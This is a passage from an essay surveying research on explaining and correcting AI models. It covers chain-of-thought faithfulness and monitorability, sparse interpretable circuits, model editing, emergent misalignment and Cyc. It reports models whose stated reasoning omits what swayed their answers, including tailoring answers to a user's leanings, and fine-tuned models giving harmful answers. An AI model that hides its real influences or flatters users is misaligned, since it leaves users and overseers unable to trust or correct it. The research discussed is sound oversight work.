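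In practice an adviser also reads records, emails and notes, which contain opinions too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Some prompts stated the user's leanings outright, and others left the model to infer them from raw material such as a browsing history. The researchers placed the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a simulated tool call. Among the answers that matched the user's leanings, they counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

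All 15 models recorded this influence less often when the text came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably close the gap between message and tool. However, some answers will match the user's leanings by coincidence, with no influence to record. If text from a tool sways a model less, a larger share of its matches will be coincidental, which would widen the gap even if the reasoning were just as honest. The lower rate for tools is still worrying, because a doctor knows what she typed but may not have read everything in the file.

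### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with false ones, since no explanation mentions everything that influenced a decision. They first reproduced the usual finding on three small models, whose reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They then applied other tests to those cases. One replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, and another made the model unlearn a single step. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations passed one of these tests, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint.

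Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations per question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in data tags or visual marks, extra samples barely raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise with more samples as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, but much of it would result from repeated sampling alone. If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. At that rate, a doctor who reads only one explanation would miss the hint nine times out of ten.

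The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is sound, but it helps a doctor less than it helps a theorist. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was faithful but incomplete, and a doctor needed the missing reason to overrule it. An explanation that omits a decisive hint also leaves out what the reader needs to overrule the advice, even if every sentence in it is true.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high on both measures on difficult problems. This doesn't contradict the hint tests, because a model's reasoning can justify an answer that the model would not have given without the professor's hint.

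A model's stated reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer even without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this problem on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposite questions and argues differently for each. Models trained to reason at length showed the problem less than others, but did not avoid it entirely.

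Changes to training can also make a model's answers depend more on its written working and less directly on the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) showed this in models trained on arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time, so that a model could score 75% by copying them. Arithmetic is a favourable case, because anyone can check the steps. Newer models, however, may be harder to monitor through their reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra this way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that such monitoring will become harder as models grow more capable.

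### Making the weights readable

The weights don't have this problem, because they are the calculation itself, but people can't read them. In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost every neuron connects to many others and takes part in unrelated tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

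The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they removed as much of the network as they could while the rest still performed well. The remaining part is the circuit for that task. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with equal overall performance.

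The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections and works in two steps:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. When the text has to end, another part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, copies the second neuron's value, and predicts the matching mark.

The researchers checked that the circuit could do the task alone and that the rest of the network did the task badly without it. Like MYCIN's explanations, this one is faithful, but each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team chose circuits that looked simple. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), people can also explain many of the surviving weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

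In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the largest models in the tests of written reasoning have tens of thousands of times as many. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Michie and Johnston expected cheaper hardware to provide the computing that transparency requires, but a developer can use the same hardware for a far more capable dense model. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading ones, but hope to learn from them what to look for in dense models.

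One circuit already let researchers predict when a model would fail. To decide how many brackets close a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside a list has two opening brackets, which gives an average of 0.2 over 10 items of text but only 0.05 over 40. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and both it and dense models of similar ability did.

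### Can a reader foresee the next answer?

Few users will ever see a model's circuits, so they have to predict its answers from the explanations it gives. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents clotting, may take ibuprofen. The model's answer is no, because both drugs raise the risk of bleeding. The doctor can infer that it would also advise against aspirin, but not what it would advise about eye drops.

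*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses two measures of how well a model's explanation lets a reader predict its answers to new questions. Precision is how often the reader's predictions match the model's actual answers. Generality is how wide a range of new questions the reader can make predictions about. The two can conflict. The explanation "I advise against it for this patient" is almost never wrong about other questions, but it has little generality because it predicts nothing about them.

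Precision may be high even when the explanation contributes little. A doctor could guess the answer about aspirin from her own training, and teachers could guess which students a model would flag. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. If readers are right 80% of the time without it and 83% with it, the explanation adds only three percentage points. The first study uses both people and language models to make the predictions. Using language models is cheaper, but they may share tendencies with the model they predict and so succeed where a person would fail.

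Free-text advice is even harder to score, because a reader can't list every acceptable reply in advance. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore tests whether the model's actual reply falls within the range that the explanation led the reader to expect.

The hint experiments also test whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer to one new question, which is the same question without the hint. If an explanation cites only medical reasons, a reader will expect the answer to stay the same when the hint is removed. In every case the experiments count, the answer changed. When a wrong hint had changed the answer, the explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini would have misled such a reader almost every time. The experiments don't show how well explanations work without planted hints, and the answers to a doctor's everyday questions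 may be easier to predict.

### Changing one fact

Medical knowledge changes, and retraining a whole model for each correction is expensive. In model editing, developers instead try to change one stored fact by adjusting some of the weights. Suppose researchers discover that a drug leaves the body through the kidneys, not the liver, and a developer updates that fact in the model. The model should now warn patients with kidney disease about the drug, stop warning those with liver disease, and give the same advice as before about every other drug.

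Editing can fail in each of these respects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent methods often fail to update the facts that follow from the edited one. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worst on questions that combine two facts, and performance generally falls as the number of steps grows. A warning about kidney disease requires combining facts in this way. An edit can also disturb facts that should have stayed the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) calls these unwanted changes ripple effects, while the 2023 paper uses the term for changes that should follow from an edit.

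Rule-based systems were better than language models at carrying a correction through to related conclusions. MYCIN worked out its conclusions afresh in every consultation, so a corrected fact reached whatever depended on it. A language model may have learned a fact and a conclusion that depends on it from different sentences, and changing one doesn't recompute the other. XCON's engineers had trouble finding every rule that a change might affect, but they could at least search the text of the rules. A developer can avoid editing a language model's weights by putting the new fact in the prompt, with worked examples of how to reason from it, but someone then has to supply the fact every time it matters.

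Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on examples of the desired behaviour, can have side effects beyond that behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the causes of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task worsened its answers to a broad range of unrelated questions, some much more than others. Changing the training schedule did not clearly reduce this effect once the model had learned the narrow task equally well. The researchers could partly predict which answers would get worse from the model's internal activity on the same questions before fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted this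 activity in similar directions for the training examples and for unrelated questions, which suggests that the narrow task and the unrelated answers depend on something shared that the training changed.

Training a model on insecure code is an extreme case, and a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters may see no similar effects. But the hospital can't rule out side effects by reading the letters, just as the pump room engineer couldn't by reading rule 4. It can rerun a library of old cases after each change, as MYCIN's builders did, but the library would have to cover every subject its staff might ask about.

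### Cyc and the proposal to combine the two

Doug Lenat spent four decades on the opposite approach. His project, Cyc, employed about 50 people to write down common sense by hand, and by 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of statements. Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of relying on language models alone, proposed joining such a system to language models in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023).

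Cyc can infer, for example, that a person who sees his daughter take her first step is probably smiling. It reasons that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant achievement, that such an achievement by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. Each statement holds by default but not always, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc can print every step and the source of every statement. It also alerts its editors when a new statement seems to contradict an old one, so that they can specify when each holds.

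Levesque and Brachman had shown that reasoning can become much slower as a language becomes more expressive. Cyc's builders wanted a language that could express almost anything people say, such as what one government hopes another believes, but a general program for reasoning in it was far too slow. They therefore kept the expressive language, CycL, for people to read and write, and had more than 1,100 specialised programs do the reasoning. Many of these programs have their own copies of the knowledge in a faster form. One stores every chain of locations in advance, so it can check in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Lenat reports that his team had quietly switched off the general program about ten years earlier, after it failed to finish in time on more than a million queries in a row.

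This arrangement preserves inspection but makes correction more complicated, because a change to one statement in CycL must also reach every stored copy. For each step of a problem, Cyc uses the fastest program that can make progress, so predicting whether it will answer in time requires knowing about the programs as well as the statements. Lenat and Marcus give an insider's account of Cyc, with no measured comparison to language models.

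They suggest that Cyc and language models could help each other. Cyc could check a language model's claims, supply true statements for its training, draw further conclusions from its output, and provide explanations with sources. A language model could translate English into CycL, which would spare Cyc's staff much of the writing.

Lenat and Marcus describe an early trial in which Cyc's team asked GPT-3 to translate a question into CycL. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the object. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3, but any error of this kind would enter a system that then reasons flawlessly from the mistake.

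If Cyc builds an argument for an answer that a language model has already given, the argument may be valid and still not be the reason the model gave that answer. This did not matter in one project with the Cleveland Clinic, because the team wanted to know whether a statistical link between a mutation and a disease made biological sense, not how it had been found. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could account for each link, such as a mutation that disturbs a protein and eventually weakens bone. The chains also predicted other signs, such as a raised vitamin D level, which researchers could look for in the patients' records.

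An explanation is faithful only if the explicit part produces the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that meets this requirement. A language model translates the question into a short program or a set of logical statements, which conventional software then runs. The program is the explanation, and a user can change a line and see exactly how that affects the answer. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can express in symbols. Where it does apply, the user still has to check that the program matches her question.
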